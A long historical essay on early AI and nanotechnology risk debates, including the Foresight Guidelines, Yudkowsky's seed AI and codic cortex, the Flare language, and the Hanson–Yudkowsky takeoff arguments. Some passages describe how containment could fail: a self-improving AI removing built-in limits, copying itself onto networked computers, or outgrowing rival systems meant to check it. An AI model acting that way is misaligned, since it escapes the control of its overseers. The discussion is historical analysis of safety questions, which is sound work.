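Compliance with the Foresight Guidelines was voluntary. The drafters hoped that later versions would be specific enough to become law, perhaps with random inspections, but they also worried that strict rules would drive research underground. Nobody had built the machine they were trying to regulate. In *Technical Considerations in the Foresight Guidelines for Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein re-examined the technical assumptions, including whether the Guidelines were justified in treating self-replicating assemblers as feasible even in theory.

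Drexler had publicly turned away from self-replicating assemblers by June 2004, when the news report *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) announced his paper on manufacturing without them. The Foresight Institute revised the Guidelines that October to describe machines fixed in place like robots on a production line. Such a machine would be inert if removed. This is a better safeguard than containing machines that can replicate themselves, because it removes the dangerous ability.

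### A machine that can change its own limits

Version 3.7 has no rule about AI, although Drexler expected automated engineering systems to design much of the new technology. Its second rule is the first that would be hard to apply to a self-improving AI. A replicator that runs out of its artificial vitamin cannot devise a substitute, but a machine that can redesign itself might remove its need for the vitamin, because that need is part of its design.

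The encryption rule fails in a different way. It protects against random mutation by ensuring that a random change to the blueprint produces nonsense. But an AI can't improve its own design unless something in the system can read the blueprint and change it on purpose. Applied strictly, the rule would forbid recursive self-improvement, which might be a sensible policy but doesn't help someone who wants to build a self-improving AI safely. Drexler's exception for EURISKO in 1986 already pointed to this problem. He expected replicators to be safe from evolution because ordinary programs don't change in useful ways, but a self-improving AI is written to change itself usefully.

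Denying outside supplies might not contain an AI. The artificial vitamin protects people only because it doesn't exist in nature, whereas suitable computers exist in large numbers, many of them on the same network. Whoever owns the processors and electricity an AI uses can switch them off, but an AI that managed to copy itself elsewhere might find everything it needed.

The broadcast architecture is even harder to transfer to AI. Merkle's robot arm is harmless because all the decisions come from the transmitter. In an automated factory, an advanced AI would probably send the instructions. Limiting the arms would still reduce what the AI could do directly, but it wouldn't make the AI's instructions any safer.

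Sealed laboratories have a similar weakness. They can safely hold replicators because only information can leave, but an AI that designs things or answers questions produces only information. Vinge's story of the captives who give their slow-thinking masters "helpful advice" depends on this weakness. A public review before release might catch a bad design, though only if the reviewers understood it.

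When Drexler discussed how to control AI, he relied less on containment than on rivalry between systems. He wanted many systems, built by different people, to check and criticise one another, as scientists and branches of government do. He also described an engineering system made of many simple programs that would buy and sell services. Such a system would be hard for any one group to seize. He inferred that "AI systems can control AI systems" from the fact that institutions can restrain other institutions.

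That inference is reasonable if the systems have roughly equal abilities and don't collude. Rapid self-improvement would upset the balance, because the first system to pull ahead might soon be too powerful for the others to check. Drexler recognized this problem when he wrote about countries. In the past, he said, a country could be several years behind in technology and still keep a rough military balance, but with swift replicators or advanced AI, a lag of one day could be fatal.

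The 2004 change is probably the most useful precedent. Its closest equivalent in AI would be a system that designs other things but can't alter itself. Someone who only wants better engines or medicines might lose little by accepting that restriction, but it would have defeated the purpose of the Singularity Institute, which wanted an AI that improved itself.

### Which should come first?

If both technologies were dangerous and neither could be stopped, the order in which they arrived might still matter. Nick Bostrom made this idea explicit in *Existential Risks*, his 2002 paper in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He ranked deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among sudden disasters, badly programmed superintelligence fourth,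 and accidental gray goo sixth. He offered the ranking only as a rough basis for discussion.

Bostrom agreed with the nanotechnologists that completely banning a technology with great commercial value was impractical, and that a single breach of the ban could be fatal if the technology was a destructive replicator. He instead proposed "differential technological development", which meant trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that defences were in place before the means of attack had spread.

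A year later, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he applied this to AI and nanotechnology. A successfully built superintelligence could help people deal with nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, they would have to survive it without that help and then still face the risk from superintelligence. He concluded that people should develop superintelligence as soon as they could do so with great care.

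The argument depends on how much extra time would improve the odds of a good superintelligence, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the first superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance of turning out well, and that if it does, it removes the danger from nanotechnology. If AI comes first, the chance of surviving both is 50 per cent. Suppose also that people have an 80 per cent chance of surviving nanotechnology on their own. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 80 per cent of 50 per cent, or 40 per cent. But if the extra years before superintelligence let researchers raise the odds of a good one to 70 per cent, the total becomes 56 per cent, and nanotechnology should come first.

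Yudkowsky wanted Friendly AI, an AI with benevolent goals that last as it changes itself, to arrive before molecular nanotechnology, and he thought that delaying it would make the odds worse. In a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he doubted that engineers could develop shields before weapons, because attack usually takes less sophistication than defence. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests. He also argued that more computing power, which nanotechnology would supply, makes it easier to build an AI by brute force without understanding how it works, and that such an AI was unlikely to be friendly.

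Drexler's 1986 plan offers a way to avoid the choice. He wanted the leading force to keep its first assemblers contained and design the shield with automated engineering, which needs far less than a superintelligence. If automated engineering is enough, people can have the defence without first working out how to make a superintelligence friendly. But if designing a shield against every possible attack takes something close to general intelligence, his plan has the same problem as Yudkowsky's.

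Vinge's doubts about control are a more serious problem for putting AI first. If hardly any superhuman machine can be controlled, the 50 per cent in the example is far too high, and hurrying to build one only brings the disaster sooner. The case for hurrying also weakens if nanotechnology looks less dangerous. Freitas's heat estimates and Drexler's factories made an accident seem less likely, but they had much less bearing on the risk of a deliberate attack, which Bostrom had put at the top of his list.

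## How was a self-improving AI supposed to work?

Yudkowsky wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology, which made sense only if somebody could build a self-improving AI soon. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set a target of 2010 and preferred 2005, because he thought more destructive technologies would probably be available after that. He wanted a "seed AI", which he defined in a post to the Extropians list that November as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. He said he had invented the term. A seed AI would start out less intelligent than a person, redesign itself to be more intelligent, use the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it reached the limits of its hardware or could develop nanotechnology.

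This definition leaves open how a program could understand code, a problem Yudkowsky worked on in three papers. *Coding a Transhuman AI* appeared in 1998, with version 2.0a in May 2000. *General Intelligence and Seed AI* followed in 2001. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* circulated as a draft in 2002 and came out as a book chapter in 2007.

### Modules for particular domains

Yudkowsky wrote the first paper after Max More challenged his claim that an AI as capable as a human would lead to a more capable one. He announced it to the Extropians list in September 1998, in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, and described it as about half finished at 210 kilobytes. The paper's contents list divides the AI into "domdules", short for domain modules, and a world-model that integrates them. It also lists a section on four abilities: representing, noticing, understanding and inventing.

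Yudkowsky took the idea of a domdule from research on vision. A camera records only the brightness and colour of separate points, and a program has to work out the solid objects from those. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed that vision does this in stages, finding first edges, then surfaces as they appear from the viewer's position (the "2½-D sketch"), and finally three-dimensional objects. Yudkowsky concluded that a mind needs a lot of specialised machinery between raw data and abstract thought. He thought AI researchers had neglected such machinery for decades because they put their faith in general reasoning.

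A self-improving AI would need this machinery for programs. In June 1999, a reader asked what surroundings the AI would live in. Yudkowsky answered that it didn't need an artificial world because it was already native to code, and that he wanted "2.5D code" rather than 2.5D vision.

Even attentive readers had to guess how the parts fitted together. In a 1999 discussion titled *Comparative AI disasters*, a list member pictured a reasoning engine made of domdules, connected to a central world-model, a single goal system, and separate systems for sensing and acting. The writer added that this might be a misunderstanding.

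### A sense for code

The module for code was the "codic cortex", named by analogy with the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. Humans have no brain area for programming. Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter who has to assemble a picture one pixel at a time.

Yudkowsky (2000) gave his clearest account of the codic cortex in *What is a codic cortex?*, a few days after version 2.0a appeared. His example is a program that plays tic-tac-toe. A person reads it line by line, works out what each line does, and reasons from there to an understanding of the whole. Unless the program is very small, the reader soon loses track of the code and is reasoning from memory about what it ought to do. An AI with a codic cortex would perceive all the code at once, as far as its working memory allowed.

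The AI would also perceive features of the code, as people see edges in a picture. One of his examples involves pointers, which are stored addresses of data. A null pointer points to no data, and a program that tries to follow one usually crashes. The AI would see when a line follows a pointer without first checking for null, or when a line's incoming pointers are guaranteed never to be null. At a much higher level, it might perceive that a program is modular.

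Yudkowsky suggested that one way to produce such perceptions was to run each line on about a hundred carefully chosen inputs and a thousand random ones. The results would give a blurred statistical picture of what the line does. He said there were many other methods and didn't commit to this one.

The codic cortex would perceive code but not write it. Other parts of the mind would form concepts from its perceptions and connect them with a purpose, such as playing tic-tac-toe. Only then could the AI imagine new code for that purpose. An optimising compiler does some of the same analysis, but Yudkowsky did not count it as a codic cortex because it isn't part of a larger system that forms concepts. He also excluded Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, because he understood it to evaluate positions one at a time without detecting patterns that recurred across them.

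### One optimisation, followed through two rounds

An example with invented numbers can connect these parts. Suppose the codic cortex contains a simulator that runs a piece of code on 1,100 inputs in 100 seconds, and the AI examines the simulator's own code. In the first round:

1. The codic cortex shows that the simulator checks a certain pointer for null, and also that the pointer is never null when it gets there, because an earlier step has rejected the null ones.
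2. The AI forms the concept of a check whose answer is already settled, and concludes that this one is wasted work.
3. It makes a copy of the simulator without the check.
4. It runs both versions on the same 1,100 inputs. The outputs match and the new version takes 80 seconds, so the AI adopts it.

After the first round, the simulator can process 1,375 inputs in 100 seconds, so in the second round the AI gets more detailed information about any code it examines. The AI can also look for other steps whose result is already known. It finds that the simulator sorts a list that is always already sorted, removes that step from a copy, tests the copy, and cuts the time to 60 seconds.

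The new concept is more important than the gain in speed, because it lets the AI look for a kind of improvement that it couldn't look for before. If the AI only got faster, it would soon run out of waste to remove, as the self-optimising compiler does. To keep improving, the AI has to keep forming useful concepts about code without a programmer's help.

The test could also miss a rare error. If a null pointer gets through once in every 10,000 inputs, a thousand random inputs have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. The AI would then have damaged the tool it uses to examine and test every later change. It could avoid this by proving that no null pointer can get through. But Yudkowsky thought features as exact as a guarantee were "too crystalline to be a true perception", and the statistical picture he preferred gives less certainty.

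### The objections of May 2000

Yudkowsky announced version 2.0a on 18 May 2000, declaring that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". Members of the Extropians list started arguing about it the next day, although some of those who objected had not read it properly.

Matt Gingell, who admitted in his first reply that he had only skimmed the paper, thought Yudkowsky had set the starting point too high. He wanted to begin with "a burbling infant", meaning a powerful learning system with no built-in knowledge of any domain. Programmers would connect it to raw pixels and let it develop its own representations instead of writing a data structure for objects. It would discover which of its controls moved which limb, and learn about cause and effect the same way. If someone could build such a machine, Gingell wrote, the problem of general intelligence would be solved and self-improvement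 at the level of source code would be "a historical footnote".

Yudkowsky wanted programmers to design the codic cortex, and Gingell rejected the whole plan because he didn't think they should design anything of the kind. But Gingell had no design for his learner, and he left open what the smallest such machine would be and how to build it.

On 22 May, Eugene Leitl, who said he hadn't read the paper yet, argued for using evolution. He said evolutionary programs had already designed circuits on reprogrammable chips that were far more compact than a human engineer's circuits for the same task, though he conceded that this didn't yet scale to complex tasks. He also argued that evolution was the only method known for certain to have produced intelligence.

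A random change to machine code nearly always breaks it, so he proposed evolving the programs that make the changes. Each member of a population would be a "mutation function", a short program that alters other members. They would run inside a simulated computer, which would discard any that strayed outside their memory or ran for too long. Eventually one of the functions should become good at changing code without breaking it, which would make further evolution much easier. Programmers would have to repeat the process for each new kind of hardware.

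Leitl's proposal is closer to recursive self-improvement than an ordinary genetic algorithm is, because the search method itself improves. But he explained only how to eliminate programs that fail. The programmers would also need a way to score the surviving mutation functions in order to select the best, and he didn't propose one.

Hal Finney, a programmer, had a more basic problem with the codic cortex. "I have never understood this," he wrote in his first post on 20 May. It reminded him of the "watchmakers" in Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle's science fiction, animals that repair and improve machinery by instinct. He found them implausible because he thought improving a device requires knowing what it is for. Michael Wiik replied that an animal might make tiny adjustments to a coffee maker and watch how people reacted, without understanding coffee. Finney expected an unintelligent component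 to make only small local improvements to code, as existing compilers did. He then asked more simply what exactly the codic cortex would do, and how powerful and intelligent it was supposed to be.

The paper's defenders gave Gingell incompatible answers. Dan Fabulich thought the codic cortex would write code to specifications from the rest of the AI, much as some mechanism in the brain turns a thought into a grammatical sentence. Gingell thought that sounded like a compiler.

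On 23 May, Billy Brown gave the most concrete answer, having found the earlier ones not very informative. An AI without a codic cortex would program as people do, consciously thinking through every step. Its builders could then replace those steps one at a time with specialised software, such as a system for modelling program components and a library of code generators. Brown also included genetic algorithms, to satisfy Leitl, and a supervising program that would give more running time to the methods with the best record. Each addition would help a little, and by the end the AI would write machine code too complex for people to understand, several orders of magnitude faster than at the start.

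This is a believable way to make a good programmer faster. But Brown started from "a very human-like AI" that could already program, whereas a seed AI was supposed to start below human level and use its sense for code to get there. He didn't explain how such a sense could help a mind that wasn't already capable.

The next day Yudkowsky contradicted both Fabulich and Brown, writing, "A codic cortex doesn't write code. It sees code." He added that a sensory modality, his general term for a sense-like faculty, was helpless by itself. This partly answers Finney's question, since a faculty that only perceives code doesn't need to understand what the code is for. But the part of the AI's mind that forms concepts would still need to understand it, so the difficulty moves there. In 2001 a member of SL4 was still asking, in a thread called *Codic Cortex*, what the faculty was meant to recognise.

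### From three billiard balls to machine code

*Milestones for GISAI*, which Yudkowsky (2001) posted to SL4 in August 2001, gave a clearer order of work for building the design in that year's paper, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*. Programmers would first get the parts working separately, and then get them all to produce one "choreographed" thought. They would choose this thought in advance and debug the system until it appeared, but they couldn't write special code for it.

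After that, work would proceed along three lines:

- **Symbols:** Programmers would write a symbol for "three billiard balls" by hand, which the AI could use both to recognise three balls and to imagine them. Later they would delete it and put the AI in a simulated world where the idea was useful, to see if it formed the symbol itself. "Three" would come next, and eventually "number", which Yudkowsky expected to be extremely difficult.
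- **Thoughts:** These would begin as fixed structures with a few blanks for symbols and end up as flexible as grammatical sentences.
- **Deliberation:** A thought would change what the AI was imagining, and the new mental image would trigger another thought.

Yudkowsky's optimistic guess was that the AI could learn tic-tac-toe once it had real sequences of thoughts, even if programmers had supplied the structures and symbols, but this is far short of being able to redesign itself. The concept in the worked example, a check whose answer is already settled, applies to countless pieces of code that may look nothing alike. That makes it more like "number" than "three billiard balls", so it belongs with the milestones he thought hardest.

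Yudkowsky divided the project into three stages. In the first, the AI would work towards general intelligence while it modified itself unintelligently, using rules of thumb that improved other rules of thumb, as in Lenat's EURISKO. In the second, it would use its general intelligence to understand its own design, and would rewrite itself from a high-level programming language into machine code. In the third, people would mostly teach it, until its skills, especially in design, reached and then passed human level. The loop in the worked example, in which the AI understands what it is changing, would belong mainly to the second stage, although he expected the first two to overlap. How quickly the later stages would go was a separate argument. He wanted the AI's goals to be safe before it reached those stages.

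Yudkowsky's list of milestones covers symbols and thoughts in detail, but he said he had left out memory, the sensory modalities and "whole bunches of stuff", including several things that had to exist before the first milestone. The list therefore has no milestone for the codic cortex, which had caused most of the confusion in 2000.

### What the later papers kept

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1999 plan called for an entire industry around the AI. Volunteers would develop its core as open-source software, and companies would use it for debugging and other dull programming jobs, which would pay for further improvements. After the Singularity Institute began in July 2000, he added a note that much of the plan was obsolete. A private team would instead build the seed AI in three stages, because version 2 of *Coding a Transhuman AI* suggested that the work might need fewer resources than he had thought.

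Yudkowsky kept the idea that a mind consists of many specialised parts, and made it the main subject of his draft *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). The draft describes five levels, each built on the one before: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. The modalities have the role he gave to domdules in 1998. According to its abstract, the chapter published in 2007 has the same five levels and discusses recursive self-improvement in the last of its three parts, among the advantages an AI might have over humans.

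That proportion matched his estimate in a mailing list post of February 2002, where he guessed that the work of building a seed AI would be 80 per cent general intelligence, 10 per cent self-improvement and 10 per cent Friendliness.

The 2002 draft can be read as a reply to people like Gingell, though it doesn't name him. Yudkowsky accused AI researchers of "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence as an equation explains a physical phenomenon. Neural networks and evolutionary programs could be trained on many problems, he wrote, but they were no substitute for a complete mind. He thought researchers kept returning to them partly because they were easy to build and worked on their own. He considered EURISKO's self-modifying rules at least as general, but hardly anyone reused its ideas because the source code wasn't available and the program was too complicated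 to rebuild in an afternoon. He acknowledged that Lenat's results were controversial and might have been mildly exaggerated.

He also explained why a designer might succeed with a crude version of a mind when evolution could not. Evolution has no foresight, so each new part has to be useful as soon as it appears. Our ancestors therefore accumulated many complex parts before they had general intelligence. Human designers can plan all the parts together, get a primitive but complete mind working, and then use whatever intelligence it has to help build the rest. This is the most general argument for a seed AI, and it doesn't depend on the codic cortex. But it does require a complete set of parts, and Yudkowsky compared intelligence to a body that stops functioning when someone removes the heart. If he was right, a half-built seed AI would provide little evidence about whether a finished one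 would work.

The sense for code remained part of the plan. The Foresight Institute's undated article *Singularity and the codic cortex* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky suggests that an AI with this sense might beat people at programming before it matched them in general intelligence. The article disputes this, arguing that computers are good at the bookkeeping in programming, but that the difficult part is inventing new concepts and understanding the program's subject, which takes general intelligence. It argues that an AI that improved its own code would have to outdo thousands of specialists, each of whom had spent a career on one of the techniques used to build it. The article adds that people already get better at programming by inventing ideas and better languages, and that nobody had shown that rewriting a mind at a lower level would work better. This is a more developed version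 of Finney's objection, and Yudkowsky's distinction between seeing and writing code doesn't answer it.

### Flare

A programming language called Flare was the part of the plan that came closest to being software. In 1999 Yudkowsky was already designing a language for programs that get better, not just faster, with more computing power. The Singularity Institute launched the Flare project in July 2001 and chose the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin to lead it. The Flare Project's home page lists a team of five, with Yudkowsky responsible for specifications and architecture.

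Flare was to be an "annotative" programming language. In its overview, the Singularity Institute proposed to represent a program and its data, and ideally the program's state as it ran, in XML, a standard format for tree-structured information. A programmer or another program could attach a note to any branch without disturbing the existing content. One module, such as a codic cortex, might mark a pointer as never null, and another could read the mark later. Yudkowsky complained that Perl and Python had no standard way to do this. According to KurzweilAI's report of the launch, he also expected Flare to let an AI inspect and tinker with its own source code.

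One member of the Extropians list objected that translating code into XML and back would waste machine time, especially in an AI that constantly swapped modules in and out. Yudkowsky had explained in the same thread that the project needed the tree structure, and that the text form mattered only for saving a program or showing its internals to people. This answers part of the objection, but a tree full of annotations still takes longer to process than plain machine code.

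The Singularity Institute expected Flare to solve problems that no other language realistically could, and *Goals of Flare* opens with the heading "Earth needs Flare". Yudkowsky was more restrained on SL4 less than two weeks after the launch. He called Flare necessary, but said that it was only a more powerful tool and that the AI's design didn't come from it. Even if Flare had been finished, the Institute would still have had to write the codic cortex and the rest of the mind. The Institute cancelled the project in 2003, and nobody ever wrote a seed AI in the language.

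## Would self-improvement run away or slow down?

Nobody had a seed AI to observe, so people arguing about how fast one would improve had to reason from trends in hardware and economics. Yudkowsky made the best-known case for a runaway in his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*. Human researchers had been doubling the speed of computers about every two years, and he asked what would happen once equally capable computers took over that work.

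The economist Robin Hanson quoted Yudkowsky's main passage two years later, in a discussion preserved in selected posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). Yudkowsky estimated that, at the old rate, computers would match people around 2035. A group of such computers would then take two years to double computer speeds. Because they run on the machines they design, they would think twice as fast and do the next two years' worth of research in one. The doubling after that would take six months. He wrote that computing power "goes to infinity" six months later.

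The arithmetic is correct:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 4 years

Each doubling takes half of the remaining time, so the total approaches four years but never passes it. After ten doublings, computers are 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and the infinitely many doublings still to come take less than a day and a half in total.

To get this result, Yudkowsky had to assume that:

- each doubling takes the same amount of research, however fast the chips already are
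- the research consists entirely of thinking, which takes less time as computers speed up
- the AIs can move to each new generation of machines immediately
- no physical law limits how fast a computer can be

The first assumption enters in the essay's opening lines, where Yudkowsky moves from a doubling every two years to one every two years of work, and then to one every two "subjective years". *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quotes the passage. The historical trend supports only the first version. Hanson objected to a short version of the argument in November 1996, in an exchange preserved in a post by Michael Lorrey. He said that computer power wasn't the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for the claim about subjective years. Eugene Leitl doubted even the ordinary trend. He pointed out that memory bandwidth was hardly rising,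 and expected chip-making to reach its limits and then stall until nanotechnology arrived.

Doug Jones, another list member, challenged the second assumption in June 1999 by asking about the time needed to design and manufacture chips. An AI could improve its own software, but it would also need faster hardware to think faster. Suppose that one of the first two years is spent on manufacturing that can't be sped up. Successive doublings then take 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 years, approaching one year each. Ten doublings take about twelve years instead of four, and computing power never becomes infinite.

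By then Yudkowsky had given up the literal version. When Hanson challenged him in September 1998, Yudkowsky replied that the passage illustrated positive feedback and was neither a technical argument nor a description of a plausible situation. He said he had no justification for continuing the doublings forever, or for assuming that AIs would have exactly human abilities. But he thought the real process would be faster, because the passage left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any gain in intelligence beyond speed. He expected the singularity between one hour and one year after an AI with superhuman scientific abilities began running.

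### Exponential or explosive growth

Damien Sullivan, a member of the Extropians list, pointed out in the same discussion that chip designers were already using each chip to design a faster one. He could see why this would produce exponential growth, but not why the growth would be "explosive, as opposed to exponential".

Exponential growth doubles at regular intervals. In explosive growth, the intervals shrink so quickly that the total becomes infinite by a definite date. A simple equation, which is a later aid and not something the participants used in 1998, shows what separates the two:

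dI/dt = c × I^k

Here I is the system's ability, dI/dt is how fast it improves, and c sets the initial pace. The exponent k sets how strongly current ability affects further improvement. The table starts with I = 1 and c = 0.5 a year.

| k | Ability after ten years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 0.5 | about 12 |
| 0.9 | about 58 |
| 1 | about 148 |
| 1.1 | 1,024, and infinite after 20 years |
| 2 | already infinite after 2 years |

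When k is 0, there is no feedback and the system adds the same amount every year. At 0.5, it improves by more each year than the year before, but each doubling takes longer than the last. At 1, it doubles every 1.4 years. Above 1, it becomes infinite after 1/(c × (k − 1)) years, so in practice some limit missing from the equation must stop it.

Yudkowsky's passage corresponds to k = 2. With researchers of constant speed, computer power grows in proportion to itself, which gives k = 1. His AI researchers also speed up in proportion to computer power, so the growth rate gets multiplied by I a second time. (He gets four years instead of two because he started from a slower pace and his AIs have to finish each doubling before they benefit from it.)

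Hanson in effect replied in 1998 that k was never that high. He doubted that doubling times had shortened in proportion to the number of people working on hardware over the previous half-century. Nor would anyone expect the doubling time to halve if the number of researchers doubled the next year. Suppose research effort has to double every time computer power doubles, just to keep up the old pace. AIs that think twice as fast provide exactly that extra effort, so the next doubling again takes two years. Then k = 1 and growth is exponential.

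### The colloquium of 1998

These exchanges were part of an organised attempt to examine Vinge's idea. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), Hanson explains that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they rarely stayed on one topic long enough to test it. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September. Good, Drexler, Minsky and Moravec were among the invitees who did not comment.

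In his own comment, Hanson considered an engineer that repeatedly makes itself 1 per cent smarter. If the task stays equally hard, each improvement takes slightly less time than the last. If the first takes a month, the engineer becomes infinitely intelligent after 101 months, or about eight and a half years. But if each improvement is 2 per cent harder than the one before, each takes about 1 per cent longer, and progress slows even though the engineer keeps getting smarter.

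Hanson thought the second case was more realistic, because people make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, yet extra schooling eventually helps them less and less. Average IQ scores had risen steadily over the century without accelerating. For decades, computers had made engineers much more capable, but Moore's law hadn't sped up, because their design tasks had become harder too. He also argued that making calculations faster or cheaper gives the economy a one-time boost but doesn't by itself speed up later growth.

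Max More accepted that someone would eventually build human-level AI but doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow. He argued that human-level intelligence already existed in humans, and cognitive scientists hadn't managed to raise it. A machine that thought faster would still have to wait for experiments and would have no better ideas about how intelligence works. He thought huge improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

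He also doubted how much a superintelligence could do once it existed, and therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". More argued that such a machine would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of them slower. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work.

Yudkowsky called More's first doubt the best objection anyone had raised. His reply, *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), describes self-improvement in terms of three quantities. Power is the available computing hardware, efficiency is how much intelligence the AI gets from that hardware, and intelligence lets the AI improve its efficiency. Power is fixed in the short term, so the outcome depends on whether a small gain in intelligence improves efficiency enough to produce another gain at least as large. If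 it does, the AI has reached what he called the "Transcend Point", but if the gains shrink towards nothing, it has hit a bottleneck.

A single constant k is too simple, because the feedback can be weak at one level of ability and strong at another. Yudkowsky expected the main bottleneck to come before the AI understood its own architecture. Until then it could only tune the parts it had, like EURISKO, but afterwards it could design new ones. He predicted a long halt below human level, followed by a sharp "snap" to well above it. With exactly the wrong amount of computing power, the AI might stay at human level for years, though he thought ten at most.

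Yudkowsky also strengthened More's case by pointing out that all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, which might mean that there is a universal bottleneck at that level. He replied that people don't design their own brains. Genes and simple growth processes wire them, and those processes don't improve when a person gets smarter. This is a good reason not to treat the human record as a failed trial of self-improvement, but it doesn't show that a mind with access to its own design would succeed. Yudkowsky conceded several times in the essay that More could be right.

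The discussion with Vinge was less productive. *Singularity – Clarifying Timing Claims* (Hanson, 1998) said most people would accept that superhuman AI and a hardly imaginable world will come at some point in the next billion years. Vinge's radical claim was that superhuman AI would come within a few decades and transform the world within a few years after that. Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that progress had accelerated for a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had since become far faster without much effect on economic growth.

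Hal Finney answered that computers might have been too small a part of the world's total thinking power to make a difference yet. At the growth rates of the time, he expected them to exceed the thinking power of human brains within a few decades, and thought they might later exceed it by a factor of millions. Hanson replied that if total computing power kept growing at the same rate, the economy would double about every two years, which might still be too slow for what Vinge had described.

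Vinge then reduced his position to two claims: superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and progress after it would be harder to understand than past progress. He distinguished a "hard takeoff" from a "soft" one and thought a very hard one was most likely, though he called betting on it "really foolish". His second most likely outcome was no singularity, because people would fail to manage the complexity of software. Hanson gave up, concluding that Vinge had opinions about speed but wasn't willing to defend them, and that only Yudkowsky seemed willing to argue for explosive growth. When Yudkowsky named others who agreed with him, including Drexler and Moravec, Hanson asked why he couldn't find a coherent analysis that had been through editorial review.

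### What economic history suggests

Hanson was open to fast growth in general, and earlier in 1998 he had published an economic model of it in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998). In the familiar slow mode, growth depends on how much people will save, and most people want a good return before they put off spending. In the fast mode, returns are so high that only the world's total wealth limits investment. Based on historical trends, he thought the switch to the fast mode might come in about 150 years. A new technology could bring it forward only if it greatly raised the return on investment.

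Hanson went further in *Could It Happen Again?*, which he first wrote during the colloquium. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson, 2000), he told the Extropians that the revised paper "basically" predicted a singularity in the next century. In the paper, he fitted a series of growth rates to estimates of world production since one million BC. The economy seemed to have had three modes, based on hunting, farming and industry. It doubled at a steady rate within each mode, and grew much faster in each new mode than in the last.

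By 2008 he had turned this into a forecast. Econlib (2008) quotes his estimate that another transition like the last two would make growth 60 to 250 times faster, so that an economy that doubled about every 15 years would soon double in a week to a month. Those figures don't quite match, because a speedup of that size would give a doubling time of about three weeks to three months. Two transitions are also very little evidence for when a third will come or how large it will be.

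*Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson's article for IEEE Spectrum, separates how fast the world changes from whether one machine causes the change. Hanson noted that a complex product such as a tractor has thousands of parts. Even a spectacular improvement in one part usually does little for the whole, and improving the same part again does even less. He thought only a few innovations affected enough of the economy at once to start a new growth mode.

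The inventor Ray Kurzweil also expected rapid change without relying on a single self-improving AI. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he recalls a Nobel laureate who dismissed Bill Joy's fears because self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that it would take a hundred years at the current rate of progress, but he held that the rate doubles every decade, so it would take only 25 years. He gets 25 by applying the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the answer is closer to 30 years.

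Regular doubling of this kind corresponds to k = 1 in the model. It is very fast by ordinary standards, but it never becomes infinite. It also does not settle the question that divided Hanson and Yudkowsky, because a steady trend can continue for many reasons and may stop when one of them changes.

J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, examined the arguments on both sides in *Self-Improving AI: An Analysis* (2007). Critics called the idea of an AI that improves itself indefinitely the "bootstrap fallacy", and attempts to build one had failed for half a century. Optimists still expected a feedback loop and exponential growth in intelligence. The Foresight Institute, for which Hall also wrote, adopted Hanson's way of measuring a singularity. Its *Singularity, part 2* proposes the growth rate of the world economy as the test, on the grounds that greater intelligence matters because it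 makes people or machines more productive. By that test, an AI that doubled its abilities every week but had no effect on total output would not count as a singularity.

### The debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in late 2008 in a long series of blog posts, with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller. MIRI later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. Both men expected a large acceleration. Hanson thought it would probably come from software copies of human brains and would spread through the whole economy, while Yudkowsky thought one AI project could improve fast enough to leave everyone else behind.

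Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. It plans to make tools that help it make better tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson's real example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, decades before most people used them. Yet the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and he saw no reason to expect a small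 team of AIs to do better.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Better tools helped Engelbart's engineers, but their brains stayed the same, whereas an AI's improvements would go into the system making the improvements. Yudkowsky called this "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term, and didn't see why AIs would gain a bigger advantage than human toolmakers.

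Yudkowsky applied the same distinction to chips in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He guessed that giving Intel's engineers much faster computers might cut the doubling time from 18 months to 17, because computing speed wasn't what held them back. This agrees with what Hanson said about Moore's law in 1998. So the case for a runaway now depended on AIs replacing the researchers' own thinking, and on no other serious bottleneck remaining after that.

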